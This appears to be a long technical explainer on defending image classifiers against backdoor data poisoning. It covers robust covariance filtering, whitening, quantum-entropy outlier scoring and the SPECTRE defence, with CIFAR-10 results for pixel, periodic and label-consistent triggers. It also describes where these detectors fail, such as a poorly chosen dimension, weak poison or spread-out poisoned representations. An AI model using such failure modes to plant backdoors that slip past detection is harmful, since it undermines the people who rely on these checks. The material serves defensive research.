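Robust statistics assumes a very strong adversary. In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath et al., 2017), the adversary inspects the whole sample, removes a fraction ε of it and substitutes any points. A poisoning attacker is weaker, because they can only add images and the network determines the representations.

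The estimate Σ̂ should be accurate in a sense that suits whitening. Diakonikolas and colleagues measure the error by

‖Σ^(−1/2)Σ̂Σ^(−1/2) − I‖,

where the norm is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If this error is 0.1, then Σ̂ gets the variance right to within 10% in every direction, including those where the clean data hardly vary. An estimator that was accurate only in absolute terms could be wrong by a factor of ten in a low-variance direction and still look good, and poison often hides in such directions.

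Their algorithm is a filter that alternates between estimating the covariance and removing suspicious examples. Hayase and colleagues give the version they implemented in SPECTRE, which also handles an unknown mean:

1. Split the examples into two halves, pair them off and subtract one member of each pair from the other. The differences have mean zero and twice the original covariance, so the algorithm can estimate the covariance without knowing the mean.
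2. Compute the covariance of the differences, and discard any difference that is extremely far from zero relative to it.
3. Whiten the differences by this covariance. Among all quadratic polynomials of the whitened coordinates, find the one whose variance most exceeds what it would be for Gaussian data.
4. If the excess is small, stop and return the covariance, halved to undo the doubling.
5. Otherwise, evaluate the polynomial on every difference and subtract the median. Find a cutoff beyond which there are more differences than a clean sample could have, remove those, and go back to step 2.
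6. Once the covariance is settled, whiten the original examples by it and estimate their mean with a simpler filter. This one looks for a direction with too much variance, removes the tail along it and repeats.

*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) explains the third step, the important one, as a reduction to estimating a mean. The covariance of centred data is the mean of the products xx', and outliers that distort a mean also increase the variance around it. The filter therefore tests for excess variance in the products, that is, in quadratic functions of the data. This test requires the variance that a quadratic should have on clean data. If the clean data are Gaussian, their covariance determines that variance, and the filter can use its current estimate of the covariance. Other distributions have no such formula, so the method depends on the Gaussian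 assumption at this point.

In the running example, pairing leaves about 2,562 differences, of which about 122 involve exactly one poisoned example. After whitening, the differences have variance 1 along the poisoned direction, as in every other direction. But the square of the coordinate along the poisoned direction has about 2.25 times the variance it would have for Gaussian data. With enough data, the filter would find this quadratic and remove the pairs with its largest values, which mostly contain a poisoned example. The variance along the poisoned direction would then fall towards its clean value.

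The filter doesn't have to remove all the poison, because the defender will score every example again after whitening. If it removes half, the estimated variance along the poisoned direction is about 1.30 times the clean variance, while the variance in the full data set is 1.59 times the clean variance. Whitening the full data set with this estimate leaves a variance of 1.22 along the poisoned direction and 1 along the others, so the poisoned direction still has the largest variance.

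The filter can also make a clean direction look slightly poisoned. If it removes the most extreme 1.5% of clean Gaussian examples along some direction, the variance estimate there is about 10% too low. When the defender whitens the full data with this estimate, the variance in that direction is 1.11 instead of 1. Clean data with heavier tails than a Gaussian would give a larger false signal, which is consistent with Hayase and colleagues' warning about heavy-tailed directions.

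### Accuracy and the number of examples

Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian clean data with mean zero, the filter's error is O(ε log(1/ε)) with probability at least 9/10. This bound does not grow with the number of dimensions, and it is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. No method can guarantee an error below the order of ε, because an adversary who controls a fraction ε of the data can make one Gaussian look like another whose covariance differs by about ε.

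However, the sample size must be at least of the order of d²/ε², times logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the running example would need about 17 million samples, but the class has only 5,125.

Most of this difficulty would exist without an adversary. The sample covariance of 5,000 clean Gaussian examples in 100 dimensions has a Frobenius error of about 1.4 from chance alone, and reducing that error to ε takes about d²/ε² clean examples. But whitening mainly requires a small error in the worst single direction, which takes only about d/ε² clean examples, or 170,000. Hayase and colleagues note in their review of the field that an algorithm with exponential running time can achieve the same linear dependence on d with corrupted data. They also cite evidence that no polynomial-time method can do so with d^1.99 examples, which suggests that the number of corrupted examples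 must grow as d² for the running time to be practical.

Such bounds cover the worst case. For this particular attack, the filter would have to check 5,050 linearly independent quadratics in 100 dimensions, using only 2,562 differences. As a rough guide, we can treat the quadratics as coordinates in the equal-variance theory, with an aspect ratio of about 2. Chance alone would then produce quadratics with up to 5.8 times their expected variance. To stand out from these, the poisoned quadratic would need a true variance more than 2.4 times its expected value, but the ratio is 2.25.

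By this estimate, the filter narrowly fails on the running example, and about 6,400 examples would bring it to the threshold, far fewer than 17 million. The estimate is crude, since different quadratics of the same example are uncorrelated but not independent, and reaching the threshold is not the same as filtering well. But it shows why the number of dimensions matters so much. In 50 dimensions there are only 1,275 quadratics, and the ratio needed falls to about 1.7. A defender who could halve the number of dimensions without losing Δ could use the filter on the same 5,125 examples. This is presumably why SPECTRE reduces the dimension first.

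Experiments also suggest that the theoretical sample size is pessimistic. Diakonikolas and colleagues tested the covariance filter with 5% corruption in up to 100 dimensions. Because of memory limits, they used only 0.5d/ε² examples. In 100 dimensions that is 20,000 examples, 200 times fewer than d²/ε². The filter's error was still only about 0.0001 higher than the error of the covariance computed from the uncorrupted examples alone. The closest competitor's error was between 0.1 and 2 higher. But the researchers chose the corruptions themselves, and in one of the two reported settings every corrupted point was at zero. An attacker who knew about the filter might cause a larger error.

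These results required some tuning, because a direct implementation of the theory used cutoffs so cautious that it removed no outliers in many realistic cases. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore adjust the cutoff by trial and error until the filter removes roughly a fraction ε of the data. This works well in practice, but the algorithm people use is not quite the one in the theorem.

They also tried the filter on genetic data from 1,387 Europeans, whose first two principal components resemble a map of Europe. Adding corrupted points destroyed the map, and the filter mostly restored it. It also removed some genuine people, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The data included only four people from Turkey, which left the filter little basis for distinguishing them from corrupted points. The same problem could occur in an image class that contains a small group of unusual but clean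 pictures.

Computation is a smaller obstacle. The third step finds the top eigenvector of a d² × d² matrix, which has 100 million entries when d is 100. Hayase and colleagues avoid building the matrix by computing its products with vectors directly from the data. Each product takes time proportional to nd² for n examples, and they need only a small number of products to find the eigenvector. This made their code several orders of magnitude faster. They also mention estimators from 2019 and 2020 that take little longer to compute than an ordinary covariance.

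### A guarantee for whitening and filtering together

Wang and colleagues prove, under fairly strict conditions, that a detector built on an accurate covariance finds the poison. They wrote the theorem for federated learning, where many clients train a shared model and each data point is one client's average representation, but it applies equally to a single training set. They describe it as the first theoretical justification for this kind of defence.

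The theorem assumes that the clean and poisoned representations are both Gaussian, with covariances Σ and Σp. In every direction, the poisoned variance must be at most ξ times the clean variance, for some ξ below 1. The poison share ε must be small, and the number of examples must be at least of the order of d²/ε³, times logarithmic factors. Finally, the separation must satisfy

ρ ≥ C√(log(1/ε) + ξ).

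The defender whitens by the robust estimate, scores each example by its squared projection on the top component, and removes the 1.5εn highest-scoring of the n examples. Then, with probability at least 9/10, the share of poison in the remaining examples is at most a constant times ε^m. Here m can be any positive whole number, but C and the constant multiplying ε^m depend on m. For example, with m = 3, a 1% share of poison would fall to something on the order of one in a million.

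The running example does not meet these conditions. Its two groups have the same covariance, so ξ would be 1, and d²/ε³ is about 690 million. The square root in the condition on ρ is about 2.2 and ρ is 5, but we can't check whether that condition holds because the theorem gives no value for C. The result is best read as explaining why the method can work, with the right dependence on ρ and ε. A defender can't use it to determine whether a particular data set is safe.

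The proof has two steps, and log(1/ε) appears in both. The first shows that the top component points roughly along the whitened mean shift. After whitening by Σ̂, the clean part of the covariance is close to the identity, with an error of the order of ε log(1/ε). The poison adds about ερ² along its own direction. The Davis–Kahan theorem, a standard result on how errors in a matrix rotate its eigenvectors, bounds the sine of the angle between the top component and the shift by roughly the error divided by the added variance:

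ε(log(1/ε) + ξ) / (ερ²) = (log(1/ε) + ξ) / ρ².

The ξ comes from the spread of the poisoned group. The factor ε cancels because less poison adds less variance but also distorts the covariance estimate less. The remaining requirement is that ρ² exceed log(1/ε) by a constant factor.

The second step checks that the poison lies beyond the cutoff. Removing 1.5εn examples places the cutoff so that a fraction of order ε of the clean examples lies outside it. For a Gaussian, this cutoff is at about √(2 log(1/ε)) standard deviations when ε is very small. At the poison share of the running example, it is between 2.1 and 2.5. The poisoned group must lie further out, so ρ must again exceed a multiple of √log(1/ε). Beyond that point, the share of poison inside the cutoff falls very fast as ρ grows, because Gaussian tails do, which is how the theorem can reach any power of ε.

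This condition looks much milder than the random matrix one, which required ρ² to exceed √γ/(ε(1−ε)). As ε falls from 1% to 0.01%, log(1/ε) only doubles, while 1/ε grows a hundredfold. The two results describe different sources of error. The random matrix threshold accounts for sampling noise with a fixed number of examples. The theorem lets the number of examples grow as 1/ε³, which makes sampling noise negligible and leaves only the error that the poison causes in the covariance estimate. With a few thousand examples per class, sampling noise is the larger problem, so a defender facing very little poison should expect the random matrix threshold to apply.

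## Scoring examples with quantum entropy

After whitening, the directions in which the poison adds variance have the largest eigenvalues. The defender must then combine each example's coordinates into a single score and use it to decide whether to remove the example. The right way to compute the score depends on how many directions the poison occupies, which the defender does not know.

If all poisoned examples are shifted along one direction, the squared projection onto the top component is the obvious score. This score fails if an attacker uses several triggers that shift examples in different directions, because an example shifted along the second component looks clean along the first. The squared length of the whitened example covers every direction, but it also includes their ordinary variation. In 100 dimensions, a clean example has an average squared length of 100 with a standard deviation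 of about 14, so a shift of 5 along one direction, which adds 25 on average, is easy to miss.

In *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019), Dong, Hopkins and Li proposed the QUE score, which lies between these two extremes. They first needed it to speed up robust mean estimation. Earlier filters removed outliers along one direction at a time, so an adversary who spread outliers over d perpendicular directions could force about d rounds of filtering. Filtering on a slightly modified QUE score takes only on the order of (log d)² rounds, because each round acts on many directions at once. This gave the first algorithm for robust mean estimation with nearly optimal error and a running time roughly proportional to the size of the data.

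### Deriving the score

Let S be the covariance of the whitened data, with eigenvalues sⱼ and eigenvectors vⱼ. Dong and colleagues look for a set of weights over directions that favours high variance without putting everything on one direction. They represent the weights by a symmetric matrix U that has no negative eigenvalues and has trace one. The eigenvectors of U are the directions, and its eigenvalues pⱼ are their weights, which add up to one. The matrix U maximises

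β tr(US) − tr(U log U).

The trace tr(US) is the captured variance, the weighted average of the variances along the directions in U. The second term, including its minus sign, is the von Neumann entropy, which equals −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ. It is zero if one direction has all the weight and reaches its maximum, log d, if all d directions have equal weight. The parameter β sets how much variance counts relative to entropy. (Physicists use matrices like U to describe quantum states, hence the name, but the method involves no quantum computing.)

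The entropy depends only on the weights. For any given weights, the captured variance is largest when U has the same eigenvectors as S and the larger weights go to the larger eigenvalues. The problem therefore reduces to choosing the pⱼ to maximise

β Σ pⱼsⱼ − Σ pⱼ log pⱼ.

Let qⱼ = exp(βsⱼ)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(βsₖ) over all directions. Substituting βsⱼ = log qⱼ + log Z turns the objective into

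log Z − Σ pⱼ log(pⱼ/qⱼ).

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of weights, which is never negative and is zero only when they are equal. So the best weights are pⱼ = qⱼ, and in matrix form

U = exp(βS) / tr exp(βS).

The matrix exponential keeps the eigenvectors of S and replaces each eigenvalue s with exp(s). Machine-learning readers will recognise the weights as a softmax of the eigenvalues. A centred example x then gets the score

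x'Ux = Σ pⱼ(vⱼ'x)²,

a weighted sum of its squared projections.

At β = 0, every direction has weight 1/d and the score is the squared length divided by d. As β tends to infinity, all the weight moves to the directions with the largest eigenvalue. If there is only one, the score becomes the squared projection onto the top component. Dividing by the trace does not affect the ranking of the examples, but it makes the average score over the data equal to the captured variance tr(US), if S uses the same centre as the scores.

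In the conference version of the paper, Dong and colleagues say there may be many useful ways besides the matrix exponential to combine the squared projections into one number. They give two advantages of the matrix exponential: it weights high-variance directions more heavily without discarding the others, and it is fast to approximate.

### How SPECTRE rescales it

The effect of β depends on the scale of the eigenvalues, so in their outlier experiments Dong and colleagues divide S by its largest eigenvalue ‖S‖ and use exp(βS/‖S‖). Hayase and colleagues use a different rescaling in SPECTRE:

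exp(β(S−I)/(‖S‖−1)).

They also centre the data on a robust estimate of the clean mean instead of the overall mean. S is then a second moment about the clean mean, and the poison adds ερ² to it, slightly more than the ε(1−ε)ρ² it adds to the covariance.

Subtracting the identity matrix does not affect the weights, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by the trace. The weights change because of the denominator, ‖S‖−1. Whitened clean data should have variance 1 in every direction, so ‖S‖−1 is the excess variance in the top direction. Dividing by it gives the top direction exp(β) times the weight of a direction with variance 1, however large the excess is. At β = 4, this ratio is about 55.

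With Dong and colleagues' scaling, the ratio is exp(β(1−1/‖S‖)), which is only about 4.5 when ‖S‖ is 1.6 and β is 4. The two versions agree closely when the top eigenvalue is large. When the poison is weak, SPECTRE's version puts much more weight on the top direction, so β = 4 has a different effect in the two papers.

The rescaling fails when S is nearly the identity. The direction with the largest eigenvalue then gets 55 times the normal weight, even if its excess variance is 0.001 and due entirely to chance. If S equals the identity exactly, the formula divides zero by zero. If the largest eigenvalue is slightly below 1 because the robust estimate was too large in every direction, the denominator is negative and the directions with the least variance get the most weight. Dong and colleagues' version avoids these problems because it gives nearly equal weights when S is close to the identity.

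### A worked example

Suppose that S has 100 eigenvalues, one equal to 1.6 and the rest equal to 1. This is close to the running example, where ρ is 5, the poison share is 2.44% and ερ² is 0.61. With SPECTRE's rescaling, the top direction has weight

exp(β) / (exp(β) + 99).

At β = 0 this share is 1%. At β = 4 it is 54.6/153.6, or about 36%, and each of the other 99 directions gets about 0.65%.

If a clean example has independent standard normal coordinates around the clean mean, its average score is 1 for every β. A poisoned example has the same distribution shifted by 5 along the top direction, so its average score is higher by 25 times that direction's weight. At β = 4, the average poisoned score is 9.9 and the clean scores have a standard deviation of 0.51, so the gap between the averages is about 17 of those standard deviations. At β = 0, the average poisoned score is 1.25, and the gap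 is 1.8 standard deviations of the clean scores.

| β | Weight on the top direction | Average poisoned score | Standard deviation of clean scores | Gap in clean standard deviations | Poisoned examples caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.25 | 0.14 | 1.8 | 49 |
| 2 | 7% | 2.7 | 0.16 | 10.5 | 123 |
| 4 | 36% | 9.9 | 0.51 | 17.4 | 124 |
| 8 | 97% | 25.2 | 1.37 | 17.7 | 124 |
| ∞ | 100% | 26.0 | 1.41 | 17.7 | 124 |

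The last column shows how many of the 125 poisoned examples are among the 188 highest-scoring examples. This count is a better guide than the gap because squared projections have long upper tails and some clean examples score far above average.

When all the poison lies along one direction, the top projection is the best of these scores, but β = 4 does almost as well. Suppose instead that an attacker uses three triggers. In the whitened data, each trigger shifts its examples by 5 in a direction perpendicular to the other two, and the three groups make up 2.4%, 2.0% and 1.6% of the class. The top eigenvalues of S are then 1.6, 1.5 and 1.4. The next table shows each group's gap in clean standard deviations.

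| β | First group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 9.4 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 15.1 | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 17.1 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| ∞ | 17.7 | 0 | 0 |

The top projection misses the second and third groups completely. A moderate β gives all three groups a clear gap, though it slightly reduces the first group's. The weakest group's gap is largest at β = 2, so no single value is best for every group.

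### The effect of spread in the sample bulk

These examples assume that every clean eigenvalue of S is exactly 1. In a sample of the running example's size, the clean eigenvalues range from about 0.74 to 1.30, and the poisoned direction's eigenvalue is about 1.65.

The exponential magnifies this spread, so at β = 4 a direction at the upper edge of the bulk gets about 3% of the weight, roughly 30 times as much as one at the lower edge. The top direction's share falls from 36% to about 28%. The top sample component also has a squared overlap of only 0.91 with the true direction. Together, these effects reduce the gap from 17 clean standard deviations to roughly 15, which is still large.

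The spread matters more when the poison is weak. If the spike is below the detection threshold, the largest sample eigenvalue is about 1.30 with or without poison. SPECTRE's rescaling treats the excess of 0.30 as signal and gives the top eigenvector's direction about 12% of the weight at β = 4, although that direction is nearly random. Dong and colleagues' scaling would give it about 2%.

Ignoring the bulk can cause a worse failure in an algorithm that uses the largest eigenvalue to decide when to stop. In *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, Anderson and Phillips (2025) tested the QUE score in a filter for estimating a mean. As in the original code, the filter removes the highest-scoring examples until the largest eigenvalue is below a threshold. They took the threshold from an earlier filter because the original paper does not give its constants.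 This threshold depends on the share of corrupted data but not on the number of dimensions, and at 10% corruption it is about 1.7. With 500 examples in 500 dimensions, clean data have a largest eigenvalue near 4, so the filter kept removing examples until few remained. Its error was 20.81, compared with 2.47 for the ordinary mean. When Anderson and Phillips added a √(d/n) term to the threshold, where d/n is the aspect ratio, the error fell to 1.04, about the same as using only the uncorrupted examples.

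SPECTRE avoids this failure because it removes a fixed number of examples after scoring them once. It still needs far more examples than dimensions for the weights to reflect poison rather than sampling noise.

### Tests on outlier detection

Dong and colleagues tested the score on three kinds of data, each with a varying number k of outlier types:

- Synthetic data in 128 dimensions, with standard Gaussian inliers and tight clusters of outliers along k perpendicular directions.
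- Word embeddings in 100 dimensions, with words from a Sherlock Holmes story as inliers and words from the opening paragraphs of k Wikipedia articles as outliers.
- The red channel of CIFAR-10 images, which has 1,024 pixels. About 4,500 images were normal. About 500 others had a dead pixel, and each of the k groups had its own pixel position and value.

The image test closely resembles a pixel backdoor with k triggers, except that it uses raw pixels instead of a network's representations. Outliers made up 10% to 20% of the data, far more than in most backdoor attacks.

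They measured performance by the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random inlier, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. On all three kinds of data, the QUE score beat both squared length and the top projection over a wide range of β, by at least one standard deviation across 20 trials. On the synthetic data, the best β fell as the number of outlier directions rose, as the three-trigger example suggests. They recommend β = 4 as a rule of thumb.

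They also compared it with standard outlier detectors, including two based on distances to nearest neighbours. On the synthetic data, all the methods that did not use eigenvectors did poorly. The neighbour-based methods did poorly because the outliers sat in tight clusters, which put them closer to their neighbours than the inliers were to theirs. These methods could fail in the same way on poisoned representations that cluster together.

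Whitening was important to these results. The synthetic inliers already had identity covariance. For the other two data sets, the researchers computed the whitening matrix from separate clean data, either another passage of the story or about 5,000 other images. They did not whiten the data in a further test on a set of internet advertisements with 10% outliers.

| Method | Probability of ranking an outlier above an inlier |
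|---|---|
| Top projection | 0.539 |
| QUE score, β = 4 | 0.626 |
| Isolation forest | 0.702 |
| Squared length | 0.723 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.853 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.855 |

The QUE score still beat the top projection but did worse than every other method, including squared length. Dong and colleagues explain that the outliers in this data set are easy to identify individually because they are unusually far from their neighbours. That is plausible, but the lack of whitening could also have hurt the QUE score, and the test can't separate the two explanations.

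For data with thousands of dimensions, they approximate the matrix exponential with a polynomial and compress the result with random projections. This version still beat both simple scores on synthetic data in 8,192 dimensions. They also tried a faster whitening that rescales only the 30% of directions with the most clean variance, and it kept some of the advantage on CIFAR-10. It would be a poor choice for the running example, because the poison lies along the 50th of 100 directions, which would keep its variance of about 0.03 while the top 30 were rescaled to 1.

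Anderson and Phillips provide independent evidence on less tidy data. They took four language models' embeddings of the word "field" in sentences about farmland and mixed in embeddings of the word from sentences about fields of study. They rescaled the embeddings to an average variance of 1 but did not whiten them. The filter based on the QUE score recovered the mean of the farmland embeddings almost exactly, while a filter based on the top component failed badly. To do this, the QUE filter needed an extra rule that stopped it once it had removed twice the expected share of outliers. It was also unreliable on synthetic inliers from three separate clusters, which might resemble an image class with distinct subgroups.

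In simple experiments, they found little difference between values of β from 0.5 to 200. The choice probably matters less in their filter than in SPECTRE, which scores the examples only once, because their filter recomputes the weights after each removal. Outliers that one round misses can then stand out in the next.

### SPECTRE's comparison of β values

Hayase and colleagues compared five values of β on three pixel attacks. An m-way attack divides the poisoned training images into m groups, each with its own altered pixel, and uses all m pixels at test time. Each percentage in the table is the number of poisoned images divided by the number of clean ones, which is 5,000. The other columns show how many poisoned images remained after the defence removed 1.5 times as many images as had been poisoned.

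| Attack | Poisoned images | β = 0 | β = 2 | β = 4 | β = 8 | β = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-way, 10% | 500 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 118 |
| 2-way, 5% | 250 | 69 | 40 | 30 | 49 | 97 |
| 3-way, 1.24% | 62 | 22 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The top projection did worst on the attack with only one trigger, which is surprising if each trigger adds one direction. Hayase and colleagues found that the poisoned representations in this attack varied widely in many directions, even after whitening. The top component was 35.7 degrees from the line between the two group means and did not separate the groups. Squared length worked well because the poisoned examples were far from the centre in many directions at once.

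The spread of the poisoned group along the component likely contributes more to the failure than the angle does, because it puts some poisoned examples near the clean centre. The angle alone probably doesn't explain the failure, since a component 35.7 degrees off still keeps 81% of the distance between the means. The worked example could not show the effect of the spread because it gave the poisoned group the same covariance as the clean one. Under that assumption, a larger β never hurts a single-trigger attack.

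In the 3-way attack, the poison was weak and had high variance along only one direction. In most other directions, the poisoned examples varied less than the clean ones. Squared length adds up all directions, so ordinary variation in the others obscured the one useful projection. Scoring by squared length missed 22 of the 62 poisoned images, while scoring by the top projection missed only five.

Hayase and colleagues conclude that poison occupies many directions when it is strong and few when it is weak, and that an intermediate β can handle both cases. The comparison supports the claim about β better than the claim about directions, because the number of triggers and the amount of poison both change from row to row. The paper doesn't separately explain the 2-way attack, where both extremes of β did badly and even β = 4 left 30 poisoned images.

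β = 4 did best or tied for best on all three attacks, but the evidence for that exact value is thin. Each poisoned model came from a single training run. The paper's full results also list 237 images removed for the same 2-way attack, which would leave 13 instead of 30, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. That discrepancy of 17 images is larger than the difference of 10 between β = 2 and β = 4. The failures at the two extremes are much larger, with 118 images left by the top projection in one attack and 69 by squared length in another.

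## The SPECTRE procedure and its original experiments

SPECTRE, which Hayase and colleagues published in 2021, combines robust estimation, whitening and QUE scoring in one defence. It makes the same assumptions about the attacker as the PCA defence does. The attacker can add images to the training set and knows the network's architecture and training method, but the defender trains the network. The procedure has seven steps:

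1. Train a network on the suspect data and record every example's representation at one layer.
2. Take the examples with the target label, subtract their mean, and project them onto their top k principal components.
3. Use the robust filter to estimate the mean and covariance of the clean examples in those k dimensions.
4. Subtract the robust mean from every example and whiten by the robust covariance.
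5. Compute each example's QUE score with β = 4.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned ones.
7. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

The defender needs the whole training set, must train twice, and must choose a layer. Hayase and colleagues used the second-to-last residual block of their network, where each representation has 4,096 numbers. Tran and colleagues had reported results for the same block because their method removed the most poison there on average.

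SPECTRE doesn't require trusted clean examples, and the defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the target label. However, a later reimplementation in the benchmark toolkit BackdoorBench, *detection_pretrain.spectre*, lists the number of clean samples and a percentile threshold among its parameters, so its results may not apply to the original method.

The defender must state how many poisoned examples to expect, and too low a number can leave some in the data even if the ranking is perfect. Someone who expects 125 poisoned images when there are 250 will remove only 188 images, so at least 62 poisoned ones will remain. In the original experiments, 62 images with one altered pixel were enough for a backdoor that worked 33.1% of the time.

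Overestimating the number of poisoned images mostly leads SPECTRE to discard extra clean ones. In three pixel attacks, Hayase and colleagues varied the number of images removed, up to twice the number poisoned. Removing more images than were poisoned caught few additional poisoned ones. This test apparently varied only the final cutoff, although the robust filter also uses the assumed poison share. In their main experiments, they set the cutoff using the true number of poisoned images.

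### How many dimensions to keep

Step 2 projects the data before the robust filter runs because the filter doesn't work with 4,096 dimensions and only about 5,000 examples. With 250 poisoned examples and 5,000 clean ones, the filter's guarantee requires on the order of 7 billion examples in 4,096 dimensions and 1 million in 50. The class is still far too small for the guarantee to apply in 50 dimensions, but the filter has a realistic chance of working there.

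A small k can remove the poison's mean shift before the filter runs. The projection keeps the k directions with the most variance, so it relies on the same ranking that causes the PCA defence to pick the wrong direction. However, the poisoned direction only has to rank in the top k, not first. In the running example, the mean shift lies along the 50th clean direction, and the poison raises that direction to about rank 32. Keeping 50 components would preserve nearly all of the shift, and keeping 20 would lose nearly all of it.

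A shift spread evenly over all 100 clean directions is harder to preserve. Most of its whitened separation comes from the low-variance directions, where the same displacement is more standard deviations. Keeping the top 50 directions would preserve only a quarter of ρ², reducing ρ from 5.0 to 2.5, and the two groups would overlap considerably.

A large k instead includes low-variance directions in which the clean data are heavy-tailed, and these can cause errors in the robust filter.

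The best k differs between attacks. In one attack with 500 poisoned images, altered with a generative adversarial network (GAN), SPECTRE needed a k of at most about 55 to remove nearly all the poison. The PCA defence removed all 500, so SPECTRE with a badly chosen k can do worse than the method it was meant to improve. In a 2-way pixel attack with 31 poisoned images, k had to be at least 85, which shows that weak poison can lie far down the ranking. Missing that poison would have done little harm, because the attack succeeded only 0.2% of the time even without a defence.

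Hayase and colleagues also tried two refinements of the projection. One found the components with a robust version of PCA, and the other learned them from one part of the data and applied them to the rest. Neither improved the results in practice.

### Choosing k and the target label

Hayase and colleagues choose k using the mean QUE score, because a defender doesn't know which images are poisoned and so can't count the poisoned images removed. For each k, they run the detector and remove the suspicious examples. They then compute the ordinary covariance of the remaining examples, use it to whiten all the examples, including the removed ones, and take the mean of the new QUE scores. They choose the k with the highest mean.

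A high mean score indicates that the full data, whitened by the covariance of the remaining samples, have excess variance in some directions. If the detector removed the poison, that covariance is nearly clean, and the whitened data show a large excess of variance along the poisoned direction. If the detector left the poison in, the whitening hides this excess.

The rule can fail, because removing extreme clean examples also creates apparent excess variance. Suppose that, in the running example, a bad run removes the 188 most extreme examples along a clean Gaussian direction. The remaining variance in that direction is about 0.8 times the original, so whitening the full data by it gives a variance of about 1.24. A run that removes the poison gives at least 1.59 along the poisoned direction, so the rule would probably choose the right run. But if those 188 examples accounted for half the variance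 of a heavy-tailed clean direction, the bad run would give about 1.93, and the rule might choose the wrong k.

In the experiments, SPECTRE nearly always chose a good k. The table compares its choices with two fixed values of k and with an oracle that uses the true poison labels to pick the best k for each attack.

| Choice of k | Mean share of poison removed | Lowest share in any attack |
|---|---|---|
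| Always 20 | 76.5% | 0.0% |
| Always 100 | 86.8% | 4.0% |
| Highest mean QUE score | 98.2% | 87.1% |
| Oracle | 98.6% | 90.3% |

The comparison must have left out some of the smallest attacks, because the full results include several from which SPECTRE removed no poison. Leaving them out is reasonable because they had almost no effect on the network, but the lowest shares in the comparison depend on this choice.

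The defender can also use this score to find the target label, by running the search over k for every label and picking the one with the highest mean score. Hayase and colleagues tested this on all attacks that succeeded more than 33% of the time without a defence, and it found the correct label each time. Trying every k up to 100 for ten labels takes 1,000 runs of the detector. This is practical at the scale of CIFAR-10, where all the defences in the paper together took about 200 CPU-core hours and training took about 100 GPU hours.

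Because the rule only compares labels with one another, it always selects a label. If the data set has no poison, the defence would then remove clean images from that label. The rule also assumes a single target label, so if an attacker poisoned two, one of the backdoors would presumably remain unless the defender repeated the procedure.

### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Hayase and colleagues trained ResNet-32, a 32-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10. They added between 15 and 500 poisoned images to the 5,000 clean ones with the target label, deer. In the pixel and periodic attacks, the poisoned images showed trucks. (The paper's own poison percentages are relative to the clean deer images only.)

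They used three kinds of trigger:

- **Pixel attacks** change one pixel to a fixed colour. Random flips and crops during training can move the pixel to any of 162 positions, about 16% of the image.
- **Periodic attacks** add a faint regular pattern of stripes across the whole image.
- **Label-consistent attacks** start from images that really do show deer, so a person checking the labels would notice nothing wrong. The attacker makes each deer harder to recognise and adds a small black-and-white patch to every corner, which encourages the network to rely on the patches.

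The pixel and periodic attacks also had m-way versions, with m different triggers.

The comparison included the PCA defence and activation clustering, a 2018 method that splits the representations into two clusters in the hope that one will contain the poison. Each defence removed 1.5 times as many images as the attacker had planted. To remove that number with clustering, Hayase and colleagues let an oracle choose the cluster with more poison, then removed images from it at random. The oracle helps this baseline, but the random removal can hurt it badly, because a large cluster may contain all the poison and still be mostly clean.

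The difference between the defences is clearest for the one-pixel attack with 250 poisoned images, which the PCA defence barely weakened. The PCA defence removed 103 of the poisoned images, far more than the 18 expected from random removal, so its top component contained some of the signal. But the remaining 147 made up 3.0% of the images labelled deer, enough to plant the backdoor again. SPECTRE removed 375 images, including 249 of the poisoned ones, and the attack's success rate fell from 89.0% to 0.1%. The other 126 were clean, or 2.5% of the clean deer images.

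The next table gives a selection of the pixel and periodic results. The middle columns show how many poisoned images each defence removed.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Attack success, no defence | PCA | Clustering | SPECTRE | Attack success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel, 1-way | 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 375 | 500 | 0.0% |
| Pixel, 1-way | 250 | 89.0% | 103 | 54 | 249 | 0.1% |
| Pixel, 1-way | 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 11 | 122 | 0.0% |
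| Pixel, 1-way | 62 | 33.1% | 0 | 2 | 59 | 0.0% |
| Pixel, 2-way | 500 | 98.7% | 172 | 186 | 495 | 0.0% |
| Pixel, 3-way | 500 | 99.0% | 147 | 204 | 486 | 0.0% |
| Pixel, 3-way | 125 | 61.6% | 0 | 4 | 122 | 0.0% |
| Periodic, 1-way | 500 | 97.5% | 19 | 151 | 493 | 0.4% |
| Periodic, 1-way | 62 | 74.4% | 0 | 4 | 62 | 0.1% |
| Periodic, 2-way | 250 | 98.2% | 10 | 63 | 248 | 0.0% |

The full tables contain 19 pixel and periodic attacks that succeeded more than 10% of the time without a defence. SPECTRE reduced the success rate of each to 0.4% or less. Accuracy on clean test images stayed between 92.5% and 93.5%, so losing some clean deer images had little effect.

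SPECTRE didn't need to find every poisoned image, because a handful is too few to plant a backdoor. With 15 poisoned images, it found none of them in any pixel or periodic attack, but even without a defence none of those attacks succeeded more than 0.4% of the time. The network has to learn a trigger before the trigger can shift its representations much, which probably explains why the attacks SPECTRE missed in these tests were also harmless.

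The PCA defence did worse than random removal against the periodic attack with 500 images. It caught only 19 poisoned images, while random removal would have caught about 68. The most variable direction must have contained mainly natural variation, with the poisoned images closer to the centre than the clean ones.

The counts of removed images are more reliable than the success rates after retraining, because Hayase and colleagues retrained only once per defence and the rates vary by chance between runs. At least one printed rate is also probably a misprint. In the 3-way pixel attack with 250 images, the PCA defence removed no poison, yet the reported success rate fell from 90.8% to 36.7%. The table gives the same 36.7% for tests with one pixel and with all three, although the two rates are far apart in comparable runs.

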